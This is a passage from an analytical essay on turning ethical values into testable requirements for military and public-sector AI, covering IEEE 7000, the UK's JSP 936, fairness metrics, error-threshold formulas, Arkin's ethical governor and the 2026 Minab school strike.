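The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) turned ideas of this kind into a standard process, IEEE 7000-2021. Put simply, a project goes through six steps:

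1. It describes the context of use: where the system will work, who controls it, where its data comes from, and how people might use it for other purposes.
2. It lists the direct and indirect stakeholders and finds people who can represent them.
3. It elicits values. Participants consider the likely benefits and harms, the effects on people's character, and the duties at stake, and can add ethical traditions from the region where the system will operate. The team groups and ranks the results, and senior managers have to endorse the ranking.
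4. It writes ethical requirements for the values that matter most. These can concern the organisation as well as the technology.
5. Engineers derive system requirements from them, partly by asking what could defeat each value and which control would prevent it.
6. Throughout, the team keeps a register that links every requirement to the value behind it, and decides what to disclose to whom.

A "value lead" mediates between engineers, managers and stakeholders. The standard sets no minimum level for any value, so two teams could follow it faithfully and end up with different requirements for the same product. It does guarantee a record that an outsider can use to trace a number on a test sheet back to the people who wanted it.

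### Civilian safety in example A

The base lies near an air route, so the people affected include airline passengers and air traffic controllers as well as the crew, everyone else on the base and residents who could be hit by falling debris. The legal duty to verify targets already provides much of the norm for the value of civilian safety. Among other things, this norm means that the crew at this base may not treat an aircraft as hostile merely because it fails to identify itself.

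Several requirements follow from that norm. The most obvious is a limit on how often the classifier labels civil aircraft hostile. For example, testers might run 3,000 independent approaches by civil aircraft, including 1,000 with a dead transponder, and require that the system label none of them hostile. If it passes, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the test flights resemble real ones. For aircraft with a dead transponder, they can only be that confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. A classifier that never labelled anything hostile would also pass, so a second requirement must limit missed detections.

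Another requirement is that the system send a warning on the civil distress frequency within 3 seconds of detecting an aircraft. The crew has to approve a launch by second 34, so the pilot has 31 seconds to reply. Testers can use a log to verify that the warning went out in time. But a pilot who hears a call to an "unidentified aircraft" may not realise that it is meant for him, so the system can meet the requirement without satisfying the norm behind it. A better requirement would be that the warning state the aircraft's position, altitude and heading, and that airline pilots in a simulator recognise when it is meant for them.

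The supplier can't meet some requirements. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues) describes remotely activated guns that protect the gate of an urban base against car bombs. The armed forces chose the guns, a commander approved them for a marked zone, and a guard orders them to fire. Base staff sometimes have to enter the zone, so a rule on keeping people out must bind the commander who draws the zone and the guard who watches it. Every requirement in example A likewise needs a named owner. For example, the supplier can be responsible for the classifier, but only the base can make sure that the day's civil flight plans are on the screen before anyone arms the system.

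### Fair treatment in example B

"The system shall be fair" is a poor requirement because people who agree on it can want different things. One person might want the software to flag claimants who owe nothing at the same rate in every group, so that their group does not affect their risk of an inquiry. Another might want a flag to be equally likely to be right in every group.

These two norms usually conflict. Suppose 4% of files in one group contain an overpayment and 1% in another. In both groups, the software catches 90% of overpayments and wrongly flags 5% of correct files. A flag is then wrong 57% of the time in the first group and 85% of the time in the second. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that no risk score can satisfy both kinds of condition, except in special cases such as equal rates of overpayment or perfect prediction. Somebody therefore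 has to choose a norm, and a programmer who uses whichever fairness measure the software library offers makes that choice without stating it.

For the benefits office, equal false-alarm rates are the better choice because the burden of a false alarm falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,800 correct files belong to people with irregular work, and the system flags 220 of them, compared with 270 of the other 7,800. The false-alarm rates are then 11% and 3.5%, a difference that the overall rate of 5% does not show.

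| | Poor requirement | Usable requirement (with invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | The system shall minimise the risk to civilians. | In 3,000 independent test approaches by civil aircraft, at least 1,000 of them with no working transponder, the system labels none hostile. The supplier answers for the result, and a separate team runs the test. |
| Example B | The system shall be fair. | For each listed group with at least 2,000 correct files, the software flags correct files at no more than 1.25 times the rate for all other claimants. The head of the office suspends the flags if it exceeds this. |

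The example B software fails this test because its ratio is about 3.2. The minimum of 2,000 files limits the effect of chance. A group with 100 correct files would have about five false alarms at the average rate, but could easily have eight by chance. The office can do most of the counting from its own records, because caseworkers find out which flagged files were correct and very few unflagged files contain an overpayment.

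Amsterdam tried to make fairness testable in Smart Check, software meant to select welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the developers tested for bias and found that the first model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. Reweighting the training data narrowed the gap. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the project. The measurable requirement gave the city a reason to stop that a general promise of fairness would not have given. The case also shows that a model can pass a bias test on past applications and still fail when used on new ones.

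### What defence methods oblige a project to produce

Western defence organisations have adopted similar lists of principles. The Pentagon's 2020 list requires AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. NATO's six principles, adopted in 2021, are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The British principles of 2022 are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The methods for applying these principles vary much more than the principles themselves.

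The British method is the most demanding of the four below. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) binds the ministry's staff.

| Method | What a project must produce | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 (UK Ministry of Defence), binding | Ethical risk assessment, hazard analysis, assessment of the impact on each affected group, evidence for yearly assurance statements | Depends on the risk: from the project's own organisation up to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers |
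| US Responsible AI Toolkit (2023), voluntary | Written concerns about the project, answers to assessment questions, a log of how the team dealt with them | Nobody under the toolkit itself |
| *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Australia, 2021), a research report | Checklist, risk matrix and, for larger programmes, a contractor's legal and ethical assurance plan | Nobody, since the report is not official policy |
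| NATO principles (2021) | Nothing directly; members apply the principles through their own rules | National authorities |

The Pentagon's toolkit draws on IEEE 7000 and gives detailed guidance to teams that choose to use it. It has some indirect force because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles. But in his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth dismissed earlier thinking on responsible AI as utopian, so project managers may now give the toolkit little weight.

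The Australian method came out of a 2019 workshop and groups its questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Its most useful product is the contractor's plan, which tells the government how a supplier intends to meet legal and ethical requirements while the design is still easy to change. The plan can also inform the legal review that Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Those reviews typically happen late in procurement, when the design is largely fixed.

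NATO set up a review board in 2022 to make its principles more concrete, and planned to have a certification standard for responsible AI by the end of 2023. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described that standard as under development. Heijnen and colleagues find that the NATO principles help guide efforts, but that no comprehensive method exists for building systems that stay under meaningful human control throughout their life cycle.

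JSP 936 uses "must" for duties and "should" for recommendations. Teams must identify everyone the system affects, explicitly including civilians and the targets of military action, and must assess the impact for every mode and level of autonomy. They must also set performance targets and show that the AI meets them. But JSP 936 only recommends that teams state how they will demonstrate each requirement and what counts as acceptable performance, which would make every requirement testable.

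The directive also addresses a technical problem that ethical principles tend not to cover. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to particular lines of code and back, but in machine learning they often cannot, because the behaviour comes from training. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. In example A, civilian safety becomes partly a data requirement: the training set has to include airliners with dead transponders, even though they are rare.

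Approval depends on an ethical risk rating. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation running the project, major ones go to a ministry-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the most senior level. The rating is based on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards therefore gives itself a lower rating and needs approval only from a more junior level. If the developers of example A assume that the crew will catch every wrong classification, the most dangerous part of the system looks harmless. British policy gives special attention to AI with "kinetic effects" (weapons), which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

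British policy is also less supportive of early limits than its procedures suggest. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), the policy behind the directive, holds that safe outcomes come from processes across the whole organisation, and that limits the ministry set itself early on could be arbitrary and soon outdated. It prefers not to filter out ideas "when they are still on the drawing board". This objection is reasonable for limits tied to a particular technology, such as a ban on a type of neural network, but less convincing for limits based on who is affected, because progress in AI doesn't change who counts as a civilian.

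### British practice since 2024

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises how its organisations have implemented the directive. Seventeen of them, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees governance and submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. These officers make sure that others have the procedures and skills to test and certify systems, but don't do so themselves.

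Organisations often lack the necessary skills. In their statements, all the officers identified the supply of suitably qualified staff as the most significant challenge. Over half of the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but the UK Ministry of Defence calls its implementation "formative" and acknowledges that it has not finished turning policy into guidance for specific uses. This was expected, since the directive's cover note describes the directive as an ideal end state for which many of the tools did not yet exist.

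The report is the ministry's assessment of itself, and it names no project that the process stopped or changed. It is good evidence that offices and procedures exist, but weak evidence that they make systems safer. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, because the toolkit for the ethical risk assessment is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards developed with the ministry's research laboratory.

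In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a more critical analysis that reviewed the directive's requirements one by one. According to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI. They concluded that the directive is a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisational capability. One way to manage evidence is to list each claim about a system alongside the evidence for it, which also reveals any claims that lack support. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, does this with evidence ranging from the origin of training data to security tests and records of ethical compliance.

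### When to settle each requirement

A requirement introduced too late in a system's development may be impossible to meet. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, a 2025 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that governments now have to spell out their principles in practical terms, and they trace concerns about human agency across a system's lifecycle. AutoPractices, a project funded by the European Research Council, therefore addresses its best practices to engineers and analysts as well as commanders. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Centre has published a practitioner's handbook, which also broadly follows the lifecycle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

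During planning, the team has to settle whether to use AI at all, whom the system affects and which norms apply. The UK Ministry of Defence requires legal advice at this point and recommends that, if the risk is major or higher, teams record why they chose AI over existing technology. In example B, the choice between the two norms of fairness belongs in planning because it determines which data the office must collect.

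The procurement contract determines what the buyer can check. If it doesn't give a benefits office access to the model's results for each group, the office can't later test whether the model meets its fairness requirement. Defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as the ministry's own (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025), but the ministry's organisations report that contract terms are inconsistent and suppliers vary in ability. The directive requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms, although a system that tested well can fail six months into use. "Appropriate", like "fair", is too vague to test, so a usable requirement would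 specify how often to check performance, what to measure and who receives the result.

During design, engineers choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide what the screen shows. Heijnen and colleagues add that developers need a way to report that a limit conflicts with another requirement or can't technically be met. Without one, a programmer who discovers ten months into the project that the radio warning can't go out within 3 seconds may change the figure without telling anyone.

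Once the system is in use, staff have to know when its requirements no longer hold. Testing a classifier over a desert doesn't show that it works over a coast with busy air routes. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to define the environment in which they have shown that the AI works acceptably, and to monitor whether it is still operating there. If the context of use changes, teams must re-examine how people control the system and who is accountable for it.

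### Objections to the method

Values conflict, and a register of requirements does not settle which should prevail. A stricter test for civilian aircraft in example A may leave the crew less protected. In example B, checking for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which a claimant may not want the office to hold. Van de Poel suggests several ways to handle such conflicts: set a minimum for each value, reconsider what the norms require, or look for a design that eases the conflict. In example A, a radar placed further out would give the crew more time and make the passengers and the base safer, but it would cost more. For the conflict in example B, the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

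Some conflicts between principles remain. The UK Ministry of Defence expects that teams will almost always have to balance its principles against each other, and it does not rank them. The method's defenders can fairly reply that it did not create these conflicts, and that a written requirement at least shows which value was given less weight and who decided this. A decision recorded this way is easier to challenge, though it may still be wrong.

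Another criticism is that elicitation favours the people the team consults. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design offers no clear way to identify all stakeholders and, without an ethical theory, no way to distinguish what people ought to value from what they happen to want. Consulting everyone affected is hardest in war, where the civilians most at risk may live in enemy territory. JSP 936 requires teams to involve "users" in development and testing, and a footnote extends that word to anyone the system affects. Read literally, this includes those civilians, though the ministry presumably doesn't intend it to.

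Airline pilots can speak for some of the people at risk in example A, and humanitarian organisations for others. The law of war also protects civilians whether or not anyone consults them, so a team should treat legal duties as fixed before it ranks values. Organisations can still overrule the people they consult. Amsterdam asked a council of welfare recipients and their advocates about Smart Check, and went ahead with the pilot even though the council opposed it. An organisation should therefore record the values it took from the people it consulted, their objections, and its reasons for overruling any of those objections.

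The most damaging criticism of ethical principles is that they change little without enforcement. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers eleven scenarios that called for an ethical decision. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional body, but it made no significant difference to their answers. In 2019, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack much of what makes principles work in medicine, including proven methods of putting them into practice and strong professional accountability. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) notes that the principles states have agreed on for military AI are not legally binding, and finds that they do not sufficiently address concerns about reduced human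 agency in targeting.

The experiment tested whether reading a code of ethics affects people's judgement, which is different from requiring software to pass an acceptance test before the customer pays. Testable requirements answer part of the criticism because a buyer can write them into a contract and refuse delivery if the software fails. But someone has to run the tests and be willing to refuse delivery, and a team without money for this work will fill in the forms and skip the tests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) include the remark that "Responsible AI is not free", and list training, skills and technical assurance among the things that need a budget.

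Under JSP 936, staff must take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The ministry itself interprets and enforces this rule. Officers can apply it with confidence only if the project has stated those bounds in terms they can measure.

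## Setting error trade-offs and hard limits in advance

The requirements for example A, the base-defence system, limit both false alarms and missed detections. Once engineers have made a classifier as accurate as they can, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other, because they have to make the system either more or less ready to call an aircraft hostile. Somebody therefore has to decide how much extra danger to the base is justified to protect airliners. An organisation can decide this before the system enters service, or leave it to whoever is on duty when an aircraft approaches.

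### Santoro's case for deciding early

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues for the first option in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and the soldiers looking for it know little else. Any white van they see may carry explosives or nothing of interest, so they look at its route, the time of day, how close it is to known threats, and whether it behaves differently from local traffic.

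Santoro disputes the common view that only a person on the spot can make this judgement. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle put them into a model. A person who relies instead on intuition under stress and fatigue has a poor basis for a decision to kill.

Either way, someone must choose between the two kinds of error. Santoro thinks that doctrine and rules of engagement should set the balance beforehand, because individual operators under time pressure will not do so consistently. He considers a last-minute human override least reliable where the stakes are highest, since those situations also have the least time and the poorest information. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, gives his view some support. He would keep people in the field, but they would watch for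 signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, instead of approving each engagement.

Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, makes a similar argument about civil emergencies. He imagines software that ranks police call-outs by predicted risk and sends officers disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. He thinks letting dispatchers overrule it treats only the symptoms, because the cause lies in the training data, the proxies used for risk, or the software's objectives. Overriding it in one place also has side effects elsewhere. He wants designers to test for unequal effects before deployment, and calls the balance between efficiency, fairness and harm a policy choice that requires democratic accountability. But redesign takes time, and until it is finished the city still has to overrule the software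 or switch it off.

Both articles contrast crises with routine services. Santoro thinks human oversight works better in routine services because errors there are visible and often reversible. But Robodebt was a routine service, and its errors continued for years. The case for deciding early is therefore broader than he suggests and does not depend on speed.

### Deriving a threshold

Santoro doesn't explain how to calculate the balance, but decision theory has a standard method. Let *p* be the probability that a case is true, meaning that the aircraft is hostile or the claimant was overpaid. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cause no loss.

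Acting does harm only if the case is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Not acting does harm only if the case is true, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which resembles the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not". The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 91%. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived an equivalent rule for medical treatment.

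The formula shows that every threshold implies a judgement about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, even if nobody stated it. An engineer who leaves a classifier at the common default of 50% has treated a wrongful accusation and a missed offence as equally bad.

### What a flag justifies in example B

Each month the benefits office's software flags 180 files that contain an overpayment and 490 that do not, so 27% of its 670 flags are correct. If the office decides that wrongly stopping a payment is nine times as bad as missing an overpayment, stopping a payment is justified only when the probability of an overpayment is above 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. A flag alone indicates a probability of only 27%.

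If a missed overpayment counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful stop as nine, stopping the payments in all 670 files causes 4,410 units of harm (490 × 9), while ignoring the flags causes 180. An auditor can also infer an office's weighting from its decisions. An office that stops every flagged payment is acting as though a wrongful stop were at most 37% as bad as a missed overpayment (180 divided by 490), and the auditor can ask the head of the office to defend that figure.

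An inquiry has a much lower threshold because a needless one does little harm. If that harm is a tenth as bad as a missed overpayment, the threshold is 9%. Every inquiry, even a justified one, also takes a caseworker's time. Counting that time as equal to another tenth of a missed overpayment raises the threshold to 18%, which is still below the 27% chance that a flagged file contains an overpayment. A flag may therefore open an inquiry but not stop a payment, provided the office has the staff for 670 inquiries a month. Only about 0.2% of the 9,330 unflagged files contain an overpayment, so the office should leave them alone, apart from a small sample for checking the software.

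The 27% will change as the rate of overpayment changes. If claimants became more careful and overpayments fell from 2% of files to 1%, the same software would produce 90 true flags and 495 false ones. Only 15% of flags would then be right, so an inquiry would fail the 18% test. The 27% is also an average across all flagged files. If the software scores each file, and past results show that 90% of files with a certain score were overpaid, the office can treat those files differently.

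The nine-to-one ratio is also an average. A wrongful stop may give a claimant with savings an unpleasant week but leave another unable to pay the rent. No threshold replaces the legal test. Even a 95% probability is only a good reason to look for the wage records, not a finding that the person owes money.

### One classifier in peace and war

Example A shows how strongly the answer can depend on facts that designers don't control. Suppose the classifier recognises 99% of attackers and labels 1 in 1,000 civil aircraft hostile, which is about the highest error rate still plausible after it passes its acceptance test. Suppose also that shooting down an airliner would kill 180 people and a successful attack on the base would kill 20. If only deaths count, the threshold for firing is a 90% probability that the aircraft is hostile (180 / 200).

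In peacetime, perhaps 1 in 1,000 of the aircraft that come close is an attacker. Out of 100,000 aircraft, the system would correctly label 99 of the 100 attackers hostile but also mislabel about 100 harmless aircraft, so a hostile label would be right only about half the time. In a war in which 1 in 10 is an attacker, a hostile label would be right 99% of the time. The label alone would justify firing in the war but not in peacetime, even though the classifier and the relative harm of the errors were the same.

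Santoro is right that the relative severity of the errors can be fixed in advance, but the probability can't, so the design needs a setting for the current threat and a rule about who may change it. Some people would also reject a simple count of deaths, because they think killing passengers is worse than failing to prevent the same number of deaths. Raising *F* would reflect this view, but the formula doesn't determine how far to raise it.

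### Hard limits and the ethical governor

The threshold formula will permit any act if the numbers are favourable enough. A hard limit is a condition under which the system cannot act, whatever the expected benefit. In example B, the software might have no technical means of stopping a payment. In example A, the launcher might be unable to fire into a published air corridor in peacetime. Such limits are an important safeguard because the formula's probabilities often come from the same software whose errors are the problem.

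The best-known design for building hard limits into a weapon is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described in 2009. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. The robot's ordinary software proposes an attack, and the governor stands between that software and the weapon. It has four main parts:

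1. An evidential reasoning component turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is a tank" or "the target is in a cemetery".
2. A memory holds the constraints. Long-term memory contains the law of war, while short-term memory contains the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each constraint either forbids or requires an attack in given circumstances.
3. A constraint interpreter compares the evidence with the constraints. If a single prohibition applies, it blocks the attack. If none applies, it still blocks the attack unless some constraint requires it, so the default is to hold fire.
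4. A collateral damage estimator searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If every combination would do more harm than the target's military importance allows, the attack stays blocked.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulation. One scenario drew on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan in which an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, and US forces held their fire because the group was in a cemetery. The governor also withheld permission to fire, however valuable the target. The result shows that the logic works when the evidence is correct, but not that a drone could reliably recognise a cemetery or distinguish fighters from mourners, because the simulation supplied those facts.

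### Weighing ethical attributes by formula

A rival approach gives each ethical consideration a score and adds up the scores. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes this for simulations that test thousands of military situations, too many for a person to judge one by one. People would design the ethical measures beforehand, a formula would set the weight of each measure during the simulation, and people would then choose among a few remaining options.

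Akay and colleagues use an invented example of an autonomous weapon facing an armoured column. The example has two attributes: force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality, where a higher score means that an attack is more acceptable. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. The weighted total is supposed to show in which scenario using the weapon would be better. They compare three ways of deriving the weights from how much the scores vary between simulated situations.

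| Basis of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly an attribute's variance is spread over the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How far the simulation departs from an expert's expectation | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| How one attribute's spread compares with the other's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 ranks higher under two of the formulas, and scenario 2 ranks higher under the third. The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection falls below 46%, so the outcome depends on which formula is chosen.

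None of the formulas measures how much civilian lives matter. Akay and colleagues argue that an attribute should count for less if its variance is similar everywhere, but their first formula gives such an attribute more weight. The second gives proportionality a weight of 93% because the expert's expectation differed more from the simulation on that attribute. If the expectation had matched the simulation exactly on proportionality, its weight would have been zero. With only two attributes, the third formula gives them equal weights whatever the data.

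Akay and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism. They assume that the commander has already approved each measure, with a range that reflects its importance, and they conclude that the results show the need for human judgement. But they also assume that someone has solved the hardest part, which is measuring ethical consequences.

Akay and colleagues remark that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, which shows most clearly how their method differs from the governor. Lowering the weight makes sense for ranking options, because a factor that is the same in all of them can't help anyone choose. But a ranking always puts some option first, even if every option is unacceptable, whereas a governor with a limit on casualties would block them all. The two methods can work together if the limits apply first and the weights rank only the remaining options. This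 order matters even more because Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could itself use their method to decide whether to fire.

### The Minab school strike

A governor can apply its limits only to facts it has. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, counted at least 157 killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

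Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. Later images show a football pitch and play markings. Weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the school as parts of an American Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess.

Less is certain about why the school became a target. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited officials who said the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had apparently still not released it by early December. The published explanations therefore depend on unnamed officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg.

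Both news organisations report that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site but recorded them in a tool that did not send data to the main targeting database. Bloomberg dates the note to 2019. The database still listed the site as military after that.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that commanders, to move quickly, bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that old records needed rechecking. Staff updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian summary of the same report, adds that a flagged target needed a senior officer's approval before it could join the list.

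Bloomberg's sources emphasize AI more. US Central Command used Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence from many sources. Some of the command's staff reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory information. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

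None of this shows that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, and notes that the head of Central Command said humans kept final authority over what to attack. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. At that time, investigators were still examining whether any AI model was to blame. The best-supported claim about AI is that people relied on a check that the software did not perform, and even this comes from anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry.

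Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. If staff wrongly thought Maven checked its records against other sources, the remedy is to build that check. Palantir has since reportedly added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If alerts existed and commanders waived them, another alert would not have helped much.

The threshold formula shows how sensitive such a check should be. Here a false alarm means pausing a strike on a valid target, and a miss means hitting a school. If hitting a school is 1,000 times as bad as pausing a valid strike, the system should pause once the probability of a mistake exceeds about 0.1%. When the record of a building in a town is ten years old, the probability will nearly always be higher than that. A simpler rule would be a hard limit that prevents the software from adding a fixed site to the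 strike list unless somebody has verified it within, say, the past 30 days.

This limit would put the military at a disadvantage, because an opening assault depends on surprise and a base may be empty by the second day. Commanders could argue that a delay does more harm than the ratio of 1,000 to 1 allows for, and for some targets they may be right. They should have that argument before a war starts, when people other than those waiting for the list can take part. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had in recent years come to rely on several intelligence sources and on confirmation that a target was lawful before anyone approved a strike. These were only procedures, so a shortage of time or staff could weaken them.

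The sources for an automatic check must also be independent of each other. The Pentagon expects AI to corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms, according to the passages of its revised doctrine that NDTV published, but agreement means little if the data all come from the same old record. Public maps help because civilians maintain them for other reasons, but they have gaps, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. A mismatch should therefore put the target on hold until a person has examined it, and a match should never be enough to clear it.

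### Whether proportionality can be coded

Software can look up or try to recognise facts such as a cemetery or a recent verification date. Proportionality is different, because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN's war crimes prosecutor observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the two differently.

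The British roboticist Noel Sharkey, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, separates the easy problem of choosing the weapon and angle that will do the least harm to civilians from the hard problem of deciding whether to use lethal force in that situation at all. The governor's damage estimator addresses the easy problem. For the hard one, somebody must supply the target's military importance and the harm that this importance justifies, so the machine receives the moral judgement as an input. Even Akay and colleagues, who want to automate the weighing, concede that some principles may have no satisfactory measure, and they leave those to the commander.

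Armies nevertheless set numerical thresholds in advance. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. The threshold determined who had to judge whether a strike was proportionate, not what counted as proportionate. Software can enforce such a rule without assessing proportionality.

A number can also replace the judgement. +972 and Local Call reported in 2024, again from unnamed insiders, that early in the Gaza war the Israeli army allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas member it attacked. The army replied that it assesses each target individually. If the report is accurate, the army fixed the balance beforehand, as Santoro recommends, but at a level that is very hard to reconcile with proportionality. Software would have applied that ratio in every case.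 It is safer to set a ceiling that no operator can exceed and still require a judgement on each strike that falls below it.

### Novel situations

Santoro thinks rules made in advance are most valuable when intuition is most likely to fail. Opponents object that combat is too varied for any model to have seen enough of it. Santoro replies that the same is true of people, and he sees no reason to expect one tired operator with seconds to decide to do better in a situation so new that a model trained on extensive data can't handle it.

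The reply applies to overrides by an operator who has no more information than the system, a condition Santoro states himself. Often a person does have more information, or can get it. A soldier at a checkpoint can stop the white van and look inside. A caseworker can telephone the claimant. In example A, the pilot's answer to the radio warning may arrive after the classifier has finished. Designers should therefore ask, for each system, what additional information a person could get in the time available.

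People also bring knowledge from outside the task. Without studying a data set of vans, a person can guess that one with mattresses on its roof, in a line of similar cars heading away from the fighting, probably carries a family. Engineers can add this cue to the model, as Santoro would say, but they can't add cues that nobody has thought of. An enemy who learns which cues the model uses can also put mattresses on the roof, and then the rule has to change faster than a procurement office usually changes software.

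His alternative of having operators watch for systematic failure works only when a system makes many decisions. The benefits software produces 670 flags a month, enough to reveal a drift within weeks. The base-defence system may fire once in its service life, or never, so its crew would have no pattern of engagements to watch. If the first engagement is a mistake, it will kill the passengers before monitoring can reveal a fault. Monitoring therefore can't replace a judgement on the individual case when acts are rare and irreversible.

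Santoro is more convincing on rules for unfamiliar situations, because "do not act outside the conditions you were tested in" is itself a design decision. This rule works well in example B, where the software can pass an unusual file to a caseworker. In example A, however, holding fire may lead to the loss of the base, so the designers have to choose between two dangerous defaults.

### Authority over the weights

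Finally, Santoro leaves the choice of balance to doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability. These are the right kind of authority for decisions about life and death, but he doesn't say which office sets the ratio, who may change it, or how an outsider could challenge it. He also wants responsibility to extend to those who design, buy and deploy a system, with different consequences for honest mistakes and for negligence. That requires a record of who chose the ratio and what they knew at the time.

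It helps to have different people make the value judgements and report the facts. In example A, the defence ministry can take legal advice and then set the hard limits and the relative weight of the two errors. The base commander then reports the current threat by choosing from a few levels, each with a threshold that testers have already tried out. Commanders know the local threat better than a ministry does, but they shouldn't be able to change that weighting during an alert. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, a safeguard that senior officers can waive fails when they are in a hurry.

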